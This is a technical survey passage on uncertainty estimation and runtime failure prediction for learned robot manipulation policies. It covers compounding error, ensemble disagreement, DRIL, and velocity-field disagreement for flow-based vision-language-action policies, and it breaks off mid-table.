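# Uncertainty estimation and runtime failure prediction for learned robot policies

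## How learned robot policies act, how they fail, and what a monitor does

Many robots that handle objects now run on a visuomotor policy, a neural network that maps camera images and the robot's joint and gripper state directly to motor commands. The network learns from recorded demonstrations, usually of a person steering the arm by remote control. It outputs commands for every image it receives, including images unlike anything in the recordings. Runtime failure prediction tries to detect, while the robot is still moving, that these commands are leading to failure. A program that does this, called a runtime monitor, computes a score from the running policy and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many of these scores estimate the policy's uncertainty.

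Researchers study runtime failure prediction because a robot that performs a task well in a good demonstration may do it less dependably elsewhere. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats capability and reliability as separate problems and argues that mechanisms built around a policy can make it more reliable during deployment.

### From demonstrations to motor commands

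The usual training method is behavior cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the network learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation. The recordings contain only states the demonstrator visited, but at run time the policy's own actions determine which states come next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated paths, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, the next action is likely to be slightly worse, and the drift grows.

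*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this compounding error. A policy that errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes, in expectation, over T steps when it controls the robot itself. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not affect later steps. This is the worst case, and in many tasks small deviations do little harm. When a failure does build up over several steps, a monitor has some time to catch it.

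Nearly all current policies predict an action chunk, a sequence of H future actions, from one observation. The robot executes the first h actions (h is the execution horizon), and then the policy predicts a new chunk. New camera images do not affect the motion while the robot executes those h actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) found that executing several actions per chunk keeps the motion consistent, but executing too many makes the robot slow to react. Eight steps worked best on most of its tasks. Larger policies often use longer chunks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026) ran one with H = 50 and h = 25 in simulation, and with H = 30 and h = 15 on a real arm.

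Chunking reduces compounding error, perhaps because the policy acts on older observations rather than because it makes fewer decisions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this on LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). On a suite of 90 of those tasks, policies that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts and chunked policies in 89.2%. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, reached 94.0%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to older states having accumulated less error and so lying closer to the training data. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the chunked policy did much better than the delayed one (75.2% against 51.6%). They attribute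 this to a chunked policy behaving like an average over many delays.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough action chunks stop errors from growing with episode length, but only where the physical system is itself stable, so that disturbances die out. A bowl slipping out of a gripper does not meet that condition, so errors can still grow.

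Two closely related kinds of model generate the chunks. A diffusion policy starts from an array of random numbers the size of a chunk, predicts the noise in it, subtracts some of that noise, and repeats. A flow policy moves the random array along a learned velocity field. Write x_s for the half-formed chunk at flow time s, where s = 0 is pure noise and s = 1 the finished chunk, and o for the observation. The network v_θ outputs a velocity, so that dx_s/ds = v_θ(x_s, o, s), and the program follows it in short straight moves called Euler steps:

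$$x_{s+\delta} = x_s + \delta \, v_\theta(x_s, o, s)$$

With δ = 0.1, the policy generates a chunk in ten steps, which took 170 milliseconds, including image processing, on the real robot policy of Römer and colleagues. Training blends a demonstrated chunk x₁ with random noise x₀ and adjusts the network until its output at the blended point approximates the difference x₁ − x₀. When generating a chunk, the policy doesn't check whether o resembles the training data, so it produces a chunk after ten steps even when o is unfamiliar.

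Different starting noise can give a different chunk, which lets a policy produce more than one way of doing a task. In Push-T, where a round pusher must slide a T-shaped block onto a marked target, the pusher can go around the block on the left or the right. Chi and colleagues show a diffusion policy that samples both routes but keeps to one within each rollout (one execution of the task from start to finish). It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because Lazzati and colleagues saw no significant splitting in the policies they trained.

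A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. Its inputs are a written instruction, the camera images and the robot's state. Recent VLAs mostly produce action chunks with a flow model attached to the vision-language model, so what holds for flow policies holds for them too.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, failing, about to fail

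It is easy to run four different conditions together here:

- An unfamiliar observation, also called out-of-distribution (OOD), is a fact about the input: the scene is unlike the training data.
- An uncertain action is a fact about the output: the chunks that the policy might produce for this scene differ widely.
- A failure in progress has already happened in the world, such as a bowl lying on the floor.
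- A failure still to come may show no outward sign yet, but the rollout will end badly if the policy carries on.

Learned robot policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven features of the LIBERO tasks in a controlled way: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and sensor noise. One VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, solved 97.1% of the original tasks. New backgrounds lowered its success rate by 4.7 percentage points, a moved camera by 37.4, and a new starting pose by 59.9. All three changes depart from the training data, but an alarm on every new background would nearly always have been false. Newer policies do better, though camera changes still reduce their success more than background changes do. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 93.3% success with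 changed backgrounds and 69.7% with changed cameras. *See What Matters* (2026) describes VLA performance on the original LIBERO as highly saturated, so a monitor tested there would have few failures to detect.

A policy can also fail in a familiar scene. When Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. The policies tended to reach for the original object anyway. A monitor that checks only for strange images or hesitant motion would probably have missed these failures.

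The standard definition of a failure detector does not clearly separate failures in progress from failures still to come. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, define a failure detector as a function that classifies, at each step, whether the policy will fail if it continues to the time limit. The correct answer for a rollout is therefore its final outcome. If a robot fails by dropping a bowl, an alarm counts as correct whether it comes before the bowl slips or after it hits the floor. Only the timing distinguishes the two alarms, and it is of limited use unless someone has marked when the failure became visible or irreversible.

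A policy's uncertainty can be aleatoric, arising from variation in the demonstrated behavior, or epistemic, arising from gaps in the data. If demonstrators gripped a bowl sometimes from the side and sometimes from above, a policy whose samples include both grasps is reproducing its data correctly. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not remove it. If the policy then encounters a bowl with a tall handle, which no demonstration included, the data do not determine where the fingers should go, and two networks trained on the same demonstrations may well place them differently. This uncertainty is epistemic, and demonstrations with the new bowl would reduce it.

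Epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, suggests that a policy is in a situation it hasn't learned to handle, but the simplest measurement, the variance among sampled actions, doesn't separate the two. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025), which introduced the monitor FIPER, points out that a policy can produce very different actions for the same observation in a rollout that succeeds.

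### One rollout, from score to response

Our example task is putting a bowl on a plate, which is the task throughout one of LIBERO's suites and one of the tasks that Römer and colleagues ran on their real arm. The policy has h = 15 and a limit of 300 steps, so it produces a new chunk at steps 0, 15, 30 and so on, up to twenty chunks. The scores below are invented.

At each new chunk, the monitor computes a score from the observation, the sampled actions or values inside the network. While the arm approaches the bowl, the score stays near 1. One odd image should not stop the robot, so the monitor aggregates over time, here by adding the last three scores. Engineers have set the threshold for that sum at 6, using a handful of successful rollouts. Conformal prediction is one way to set such a threshold while bounding the rate of false alarms. At step 90, the fingers close off centre on the rim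 and the score jumps to 3. The sum is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, which is below the threshold, so the arm keeps moving. At step 105, the score is 2.5 and the sum reaches 6.5, so the alarm sounds. Without intervention, the bowl would slip out at step 130. The robot might respond by stopping, putting the bowl down and trying again, or calling a person.

Each part involves a trade-off. A threshold of 2.8 on single scores would have raised the alarm one chunk earlier, but it would also have raised one whenever a passing shadow lifted a single score to 3. Agia and colleagues add up all scores since the start of the rollout, which detects faint but persistent problems. When Römer and colleagues compared such running totals with a sliding window in the FIPER paper, the totals detected failures much later, mostly because failed rollouts last longer and so accumulate higher totals. *Detecting and Explaining Robot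 Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires the score to stay above the threshold for three consecutive frames and sets the threshold to flag 5% of the successful rollouts used for fitting.

### How to measure a monitor

By convention, a failed rollout is a positive and a successful one is a negative. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm at any step. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts in which it raises none, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − TNR. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR. Plain accuracy can be high even for a useless monitor. If the policy succeeds nine times in ten, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

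AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but not that it could have been found in advance.

Normalized detection time is the step of the first alarm in a failed rollout divided by the maximum rollout length. In the bowl example it is 105/300, or 0.35. On its own it is easy to game, since a monitor that sounds at the first step of every rollout gets a perfect 0. For this reason the FIPER paper proposed timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), in which a detected failure counts 1 minus its detection time (DT) and a missed one counts nothing:

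$$\mathrm{TWA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{detected failures}} (1-\mathrm{DT}) \;+\; \mathrm{TNR}\right)$$

The table works this out for five imaginary monitors.

| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Mean detection time | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
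| Always right, but only at the last step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sensitive | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

A monitor that does nothing therefore has a TWA of 0.5, so a published value of 0.60 is a modest gain. The monitors in the last two rows have the same TWA, but one interrupts 35% of good rollouts and the other 7%. Anyone who has to deal with the interruptions needs TPR and TNR separately.

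Papers also compute the timing differently. The FIPER paper divides the alarm step by the length of the task's longest rollout, whereas *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which expands TWA as "time-weighted accuracy", divides it by the length of each failed rollout. If the trial with the bowl ends when the bowl drops at step 130, the alarm at step 105 has a detection time of 0.35 when divided by the 300-step limit and 0.81 when divided by the rollout's own length. *ReAP* (2026) averages detection time over all failures and counts each missed failure as 1. If a monitor catches half of the failures at a detection time of 0.2, its mean is 0.6 under this method, but the FIPER paper would report 0.2 because it averages only over detected failures.

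## Disagreement among an ensemble of behavior-cloned policies

One way to estimate a policy's epistemic uncertainty is to train the same policy several times and check whether the members of the resulting ensemble agree. Each member starts from different random weights and often learns from a different resample of the demonstrations. At run time, every member receives the same observation, and the monitor uses the variance among their actions as its uncertainty score.

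### Why members agree on familiar states

Training moves every member's output towards the demonstrated actions, so the members differ little where there are many demonstrations. Away from the demonstrations, training does not make them agree, and each member's output depends on its initial weights and the demonstrations it was trained on. Resampling the training data for each member increases these differences. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws N recorded steps at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N, so each member's training set omits about 37% of the steps.

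In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) calculate the variance among ensemble members for a policy that chooses between two actions. Each member's probability of choosing the first action is drawn at random from the values that are plausible given the demonstrations. In a state that no demonstration visited, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. If ten demonstrations had visited the state and all taken the same action, the same formula would give about 0.006.

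Neural networks have no such formula. In practice, an ensemble is a few trained networks, which may differ less from one another than the data would allow.

### Separating disagreement from variety

Suppose that for an observation o, member m predicts actions with mean μ_m and variance σ_m². Treat the M members as one large policy that picks a member at random and then samples an action from it. The law of total variance splits the spread of its actions in two:

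$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(o) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(o)-\bar\mu(o)\bigr)^2$$

The mean of the members' variances measures the variation each member learned from the demonstrations and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the members' means measures their disagreement and represents epistemic uncertainty.

In an invented example, an ensemble has three members, and the action is a single number, the sideways position in centimetres at which the gripper closes on a bowl. Demonstrators gripped the usual bowl at 2 cm or 8 cm, on opposite sides of the rim, about equally often. Each member has learned both grasps, so its predicted distribution has a mean close to 5 cm and a variance close to 9 cm². When the robot is given a bowl with a tall handle instead, each member's predictions concentrate around a different position.

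| | Usual bowl | Bowl with tall handle |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means (cm) | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 2.0, 5.0, 8.0 |
| Members' variances (cm²) | 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mean of the variances | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance of the means | 0.01 | 6.00 |
| Total variance | 9.01 | 7.00 |

A monitor that raised an alarm when the total variance exceeded 8 would stop the robot at the usual bowl and let it continue with the strange one. The variance of the means is correctly higher for the strange bowl.

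In a standard deep ensemble, each member outputs a mean and a variance, so the program can compute both the disagreement term and the variety term. Members trained to minimise plain squared error output only a mean, so they give only the disagreement term. That is enough for a monitor as long as the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task.

### Deciding when a novice may act

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used disagreement during training. Their starting point was DAgger, an algorithm from the same paper by Ross and colleagues that bounded compounding error. In DAgger a half-trained policy, the novice, controls the system for part of the time, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right actions, and the novice then learns from the enlarged dataset. This is risky on real hardware because the novice may crash. EnsembleDAgger lets the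 novice act at a given step only if two conditions hold:

$$\lVert \bar a_{\mathrm{nov}} - a_{\mathrm{exp}} \rVert^2 \le \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2_{\mathrm{nov}} \le \chi$$

The discrepancy rule limits the distance between the ensemble's mean action and the expert's action, and the doubt rule limits the variance among the members' actions. If either limit is exceeded, the expert acts.

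The doubt rule uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for danger. This assumes that experts keep away from failure states, so a state unlike the demonstrated ones is more likely to be close to a failure. Menda and colleagues point out that this does not hold when the expert has to pass close to danger to finish the task. They also assume that the expert mostly acts in one way in each state.

They first tested an ensemble of ten networks on a simulated pendulum, setting the thresholds so that both rules let the novice act in the same fraction of all possible states. Under the doubt rule, these states were near the ones the expert had labeled. Under the discrepancy rule they were scattered, because in some regions the novice's output matched the expert's by chance. With thresholds fixed in advance, the doubt rule produced no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds, while the discrepancy rule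 produced some at both thresholds they tried. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the doubt rule produced a better novice for the same loss in the joint score of expert and novice. Combining the rules was always more cautious, and in one setting it produced a slightly better novice than the doubt rule alone.

The doubt rule can monitor a robot working alone because it needs only the ensemble, whereas the discrepancy rule needs the expert's action at every step. However, the expert in these tests took over as soon as the variance rose, so the tests show little about how often high variance would have led to failure.

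### One network in place of many

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at every training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at run time. It passes the same observation through the network several times, with different units off each time, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. Only one network has to be trained, but every decision still needs several passes.

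Menda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout by fitting a wavy curve to eight points. Their reference was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose error bars widen away from the data in a principled way. By eye, the ensembles' error bars were closer to the reference than dropout's were. A plain ensemble also needed 300 passes over the data, compared with 2,400 for dropout. One curve with noise-free data is weak evidence, and dropout has done well enough in control tasks. Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023), in *DADAgger*, used dropout in a simulated car race to choose which states an expert should label. When the expert labelled the 20% of states with the highest dropout variance, all five runs produced a policy that could complete a lap. When the expert labelled a random 20%, two of five did. Five runs per setting is a small sample, but the gap is large.

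### Disagreement as a penalty

Brantley and colleagues used the variance as a training signal. Their method, disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL), trains five policies on bootstrap samples and then freezes them. It then trains another policy, the learner, by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The learner receives +1 at each step where the ensemble's variance is below a threshold and −1 where it is above. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the variance on the demonstrations. Between these updates, the learner continues to train on copying the demonstrations.

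Over T steps, DRIL's extra cost compared with the expert is at most 3uκεT, where u limits the cost of a single wrong action and κ depends on the task and the ensemble. The corresponding bound for behavior cloning is T²ε, as in the compounding-error result. κ is the minimum of α/β over all sets of states, where α is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a state in the set more often than the expert does, and β is the smallest ensemble variance outside the set. In the two-action example, κ is about 12 and u is 1, so with ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000 the bound is about 36, compared with 1,000 for behavior cloning. The bound is useful only if the ensemble members disagree outside the demonstrated states, because κ grows without limit as their variance there falls towards zero.

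DRIL did well on Atari games. With three demonstrations of Breakout, it scored 286.7 and cloning scored 2.7. With dropout instead of an ensemble, DRIL scored 205.4, though dropout did slightly better than the ensemble on two other games. On most of the continuous control tasks, which are closer to robotics, DRIL performed about as well as cloning. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, ran the dropout version on four simulated walkers and runners. It beat cloning on one and lost on three, scoring −1,416 on HalfCheetah against cloning's 509. They left out the continued copying to compare reward functions alone, which makes the comparison a fair test of the disagreement reward but puts DRIL as a whole at a serious disadvantage. In Brantley and colleagues' own tests, DRIL scored only 78.3 on Breakout without the continued copying.

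The most informative test for anyone building a monitor comes from *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026). The task was to steer a simulated race car from images. A Gaussian policy samples commands from a bell curve, so some exceed the limits of the steering and pedals and have to be clipped. A Beta policy samples from a bounded distribution, which keeps every command within those limits. The ensemble consisted of five Gaussian policies in every case. The table gives mean scores over 100 episodes, with actions sampled from the policy. The demonstrations came from an expert whose actions stayed in range. A score of 900 counts as solving the task.

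| Learner and number of demonstrations | Cloning alone | Best DRIL checkpoint | End of DRIL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 | 75 | 341 | 184 |
| Gaussian, 20 | 137 | 720 | 240 |
| Beta, 1 | 161 | 200 | 99 |
| Beta, 20 | 794 | 738 | 267 |

With the Beta learner, the ensemble's variance often stayed below the threshold even while the car was leaving the track. The reward was therefore +1 at nearly every step, which gave the learner almost no signal. A runtime monitor using the same ensemble and threshold would have raised no alarm during these failures.

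Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute the decline of the Beta policies to this constant reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian learners also got worse by the end of training, and their variance did sometimes cross the threshold. Larger ensembles and wider networks did not stop the decline. The scoring formula may have contributed. The score is aᵀΣa, where Σ is the covariance of the members' predictions and a is the learner's action, so it shrinks with the square of the action. For the same Σ, a command of 0.1 scores a hundredth of what a command of 1 in the same direction scores. The study also ran each configuration only once and picked the best checkpoints using the true game score, which DRIL is supposed to do without.

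### Ensembles that watch a robot arm

In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a simulated laboratory task in which a robot arm lifts a vial, moves it and inserts it into a rack. They trained up to 15 recurrent policies, each on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations. The robot executes the average of the policies' actions. A scripted controller takes over if the variance stays above a threshold for long enough in more than two of the arm's seven action components. The threshold is a chosen quantile, such as the 90th percentile, of the variance in the ensemble's successful rollouts.

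With five policies, success at moving the vial rose from 63.7% to 98.3% when the switch was active. With 15 policies, success at insertion rose from 42% to 68%. These figures measure the detector and the backup controller together. For the detector alone, Jones and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.90 for lifting, 0.91 for moving and 0.87 for insertion. F1 combines the share of failures the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. These scores come from the best setting in a search, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. When a single high reading in the window was enough for an alarm, F1 was 0.67, the same score a monitor would get by flagging every rollout if half of them failed. Requiring the variance to stay high therefore accounted for much of the detector's performance. Some failures never triggered the switch. For example, a vial could sit slightly wrong in the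 rack while the variance remained below the threshold.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble that works from images in a simulator of a surgical robot, whereas the policies in the previous system receive object positions as numbers. Its members are diffusion policies (four in the illustrated version). They all learned from the same roughly 100 demonstrations of needle insertion and differ only through the randomness of training. A program with access to the true needle position generated the demonstrations. Each member predicts a chunk of H = 8 actions from the endoscope image and the arm's state, and the robot executes the first h = 4 actions of the average chunk. The score at each step is the largest absolute entry in the covariance matrix of the members' actions. The system fits a bell curve to scores from calibration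 runs in normal conditions, then uses a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level to decide whether a new score is consistent with it. If the score is not, the system is designed to return control to the surgeon, but in the experiments the policy kept running so that its behavior could be observed.

Empleo and colleagues disturbed the task in several ways:

- The needle fell at step 8, and the detector flagged it at step 30. By then the robot had started five more chunks. They suggest that the delay arose because the arm and the artificial tissue mostly hid the needle from the camera.
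- The camera stood at a poor angle that training had never included. The score was high throughout.
- The tissue pad moved while the needle was still approaching. The score often stayed normal, and the policy simply followed the pad. This is the right result, because training had included many pad positions.
- The pad moved after the needle had gone in. The score rose around step 70.

So the ensemble separated harmless changes from some harmful ones, which a simple detector of strange images might not have done. But the detector used the maximum score across all 8 to 27 runs of a scenario. A robot on a single run has only that run's score, so these results don't give a true positive or false-alarm rate for individual runs.

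### Objections and replies

The members may all make the same mistake, because they share an architecture and most of their data and so can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Haridas and colleagues saw confident wrong predictions with dropout, and in one experiment 30 of 50 rounds ended in roughly the same failure. They conclude that the predictors must be partly independent. The usual remedy is to train the members differently, using different starting weights, bootstrap samples or, as Jones and colleagues did, separate quarters of the data. This lowers each member's accuracy, although averaging recovers some of it. On the lifting task, one policy succeeded in 75.7% of attempts and ten together in 93%. Resampling only helps with situations that some demonstrations cover and others do not. If every demonstration shows the robot picking up the alphabet soup, every member will probably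 reach for the soup when someone asks for tomato sauce, and their variance will be low. Adding members would only estimate that low variance more precisely.

A threshold that works for one policy may not work for another. In the racing study, the same ensemble and threshold rule gave one learner an informative reward and the other almost none. The remedy is to calibrate on rollouts of the policy that will run, as both Jones and colleagues and Empleo and colleagues did. Petrazzini and Antonelo propose using an ensemble of the same class as the learner but have not yet tested it. Recalibration can correct the scale of a score, but it can't help if the variance is just as low in failures as in successes.

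The most practical objection to ensembles is that training and computation both grow in proportion to the number of members. The diffusion policies in the suturing system need 100 denoising steps each, so four of them need 400 network evaluations per chunk. If one policy takes 170 milliseconds for a chunk, four in sequence take 680. Running them in parallel removes most of the delay but requires hardware that can hold all four. Jones and colleagues chose small recurrent networks over diffusion policies partly for this reason. Ensembles don't have to be large, though. Five members gave the best result for moving the vial, and for insertion without the switch, 15 members did worse than ten. Dropout avoids the extra training but requires a network with dropout layers. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) is aimed at policies that are already trained, as large VLAs usually are.

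The hardest problem is that current policies sample their actions. A diffusion or flow policy outputs one action chunk at a time, without a mean or variance. Suppose each of the three members samples one grasp for the usual bowl, and the samples are 2, 8 and 2 cm. Their variance is 8, higher than the 6 for the bowl with the tall handle, although every member has learned to grasp the usual bowl correctly. Their average, 4 cm, is a grasp that nobody demonstrated, so executing the ensemble's average action is also risky. Empleo and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish several valid motions from ignorance, and Petrazzini and Antonelo expect the same difficulty with any policy that has learned several good actions for one state.

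Drawing many samples from each member and comparing the means removes most of this false disagreement but takes more computation. Comparing means can also hide real disagreement. If one member samples 2 cm and 8 cm equally often and another always samples 5 cm, their means are identical. Detecting the difference requires comparing the members' whole distributions, which Römer and colleagues approximate for flow policies by comparing velocity fields instead of finished actions.

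## Measuring what a flow policy does not know

A flow policy's velocity field determines its whole distribution over action chunks, so two policies that have learned the same grasps have similar fields even when they sample different grasps. Römer and colleagues compare these fields with a score they call velocity-field disagreement (VFD). VFD needs at least two trained policies, so other researchers have looked for estimates that need only one.

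### From mutual information to velocity fields

Suppose many settings of a network's weights θ fit the training data about equally well. For an observation o, each setting gives a distribution over chunks x, and averaging these distributions gives a mixture. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the mixture minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. This difference equals the mutual information between x and θ, which is how much one could learn from a sampled chunk about which weights produced it. If every setting gives the same distribution, the difference is zero, even if the chunks vary widely.

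In practice, an ensemble of M members stands in for all the plausible settings. Write p_i for member i's distribution and p̄ for the members' average. Then

$$I(x;\theta \mid o) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p_j)$$

Here D_KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The inequality replaces the mixture with pairs of members, and it holds because the divergence is convex in its second argument. It can be loose because the middle expression can't exceed ln M, which is 0.69 for two members, while the right-hand side has no upper limit. Having no limit probably helps a monitor, which can't use a score that has reached its maximum to tell a strange scene from a very strange one.

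Computing the divergence between two flow policies directly would require the probability of each sampled chunk, which is too expensive for chunks of several hundred numbers. Römer and colleagues prove that the velocities are enough:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_s \sim p^1_s}\bigl\|u^1_s(x_s,o)-u^2_s(x_s,o)\bigr\|^2 \, ds$$

The proof tracks the divergence between the two policies along the flow. The divergence is zero at s = 0 because both policies start from the same noise. It then grows at a rate equal to the expected dot product of two differences, one between the policies' velocities and one between the gradients of their log-densities. When flow matching blends noise and data along straight lines, the gradient of the log-density at x is (s·u − x)/(1 − s), where u is the velocity at x. The gradients therefore differ by s/(1 − s) times the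 difference in velocity, so the growth rate is the expected squared difference in velocity, weighted by s/(1 − s).

The weight is small early on, when the chunk is still mostly noise and a difference in direction has little effect on the density. It grows without limit as s approaches 1. With a step size of 0.1, the last evaluation is at s = 0.9, where the weight is 9.

### A check with two Gaussians

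The theorem is easy to check for two members whose actions are single, normally distributed numbers. If both distributions have variance 1 and their means differ by D, the textbook formula gives a divergence of D²/2.

For a member with mean μ, the half-formed action at flow time s has mean sμ and variance V = 1 − 2s + 2s². The velocity is the expected difference between the finished action and the noise, given the current value x:

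$$u_s(x) = \mu + \frac{2s-1}{V}\,(x - s\mu)$$

Subtracting one member's velocity from the other's leaves D(1 − s)/(1 − 2s + 2s²), which is the same at every x. The theorem then gives

$$D^2\int_0^1 \frac{s(1-s)}{(1-2s+2s^2)^2}\,ds \;=\; D^2\left[\frac{2s-1}{4(1-2s+2s^2)}\right]_0^1 \;=\; \frac{D^2}{2}$$

as it should. Replacing the integral with a sum over s = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 gives 0.498 D², so ten steps are plenty in this case.

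The three members placed the gripper at 2, 5 and 8 cm on the bowl with the tall handle. If their distributions are normal with variance 1, the pairwise divergences are 4.5, 4.5 and 18, which average 9. For the usual bowl, the average is close to zero because all three members have learned the same two grasps. VFD also distinguishes a member that alternates between 2 and 8 cm from one that always picks 5 cm, because the first member's velocity field splits the noise into two streams and the second's does not.

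The theorem applies only to exact velocity fields. Trained networks approximate these fields, so for real policies VFD is an estimate motivated by the theorem and may differ from the true divergence.

### Computing the score

Training several large policies from scratch would be far too expensive, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy M times on the same data, shuffled differently each time. Most of their experiments use M = 2. To score an observation, the program does the following:

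1. It draws random noise for a small batch of chunks.
2. Each member turns the noise into chunks with the usual ten Euler steps.
3. At every step, the other members compute their velocities for the same half-formed chunk and the same observation.
4. The program squares the differences in velocity, multiplies them by s/(1 − s), and averages over steps, samples and pairs of members.

While the robot is moving, a version with less computation is enough. The acting policy has to integrate its own chunks anyway, so the program follows only that policy's path, and the other members compute velocities at four points along it (s = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8).

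### Uncertainty and success across tasks

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high on tasks the policy has not yet learned. Römer and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10), a suite of ten longer LIBERO tasks. They fine-tuned each policy over 15 rounds, adding five randomly chosen demonstrations per round. In each round, they compared each task's success rate with the mean uncertainty of its starting observations.

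The table gives the rank correlation with its sign reversed, so 1 would mean success always falls as uncertainty rises. SmolVLA (550 million parameters) and X-VLA (900 million) are VLAs. FastWAM (6 billion) is a world-action model, which learns to predict future images as well as actions.

| Score | What it measures | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | Difference between two policies' velocity fields | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
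| GU | Variance between two policies' finished chunks, from shared noise | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Action-L2 | Distance between two policies' finished chunks, from separate noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| DECU | Difference in velocity at one very late flow time | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ACE | Spread of one policy's sampled chunks | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

The comparison with Action-L2 tests the idea most directly because VFD and Action-L2 use the same ensemble. Action-L2 compares chunks that started from different noise, so ordinary variety in the demonstrations inflates it. GU removes much of this effect by giving both policies the same noise, and its results are the closest to VFD's. With only three training runs per policy, VFD's lead over GU is less certain in some cases than in others. On FastWAM, the lead is 0.17, equal to VFD's standard deviation across runs.

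Römer and colleagues also reworded each task's instruction in four increasingly different ways without changing the scene. VFD tracked the resulting drop in success more steadily than the other scores. A larger ensemble hardly changed the correlations with success.

### Alarms during a rollout

The same paper tests VFD as a runtime monitor in three settings. In Push-T, the scenes were unchanged, but the policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations and succeeded in 20% of rollouts. On LIBERO-Plus, SmolVLA ran under six of the benchmark's seven kinds of change and succeeded in 49% of rollouts. On the real arm, with new objects such as fruit or a pan in the background, 85 of 152 rollouts succeeded. For each task, Römer and colleagues took the highest score from each of 10 or 20 successful calibration rollouts in unchanged conditions and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores.

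VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 72% over the three settings, 8 percentage points above the next-best method, logpZO. Its true negative rate was 81%, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND-OE, two baselines that detect unfamiliar observations. The table gives the results for each setting.

| Setting | Score | TPR | TNR | Mean detection time | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
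| LIBERO-Plus | VFD | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| LIBERO-Plus | logpZO | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
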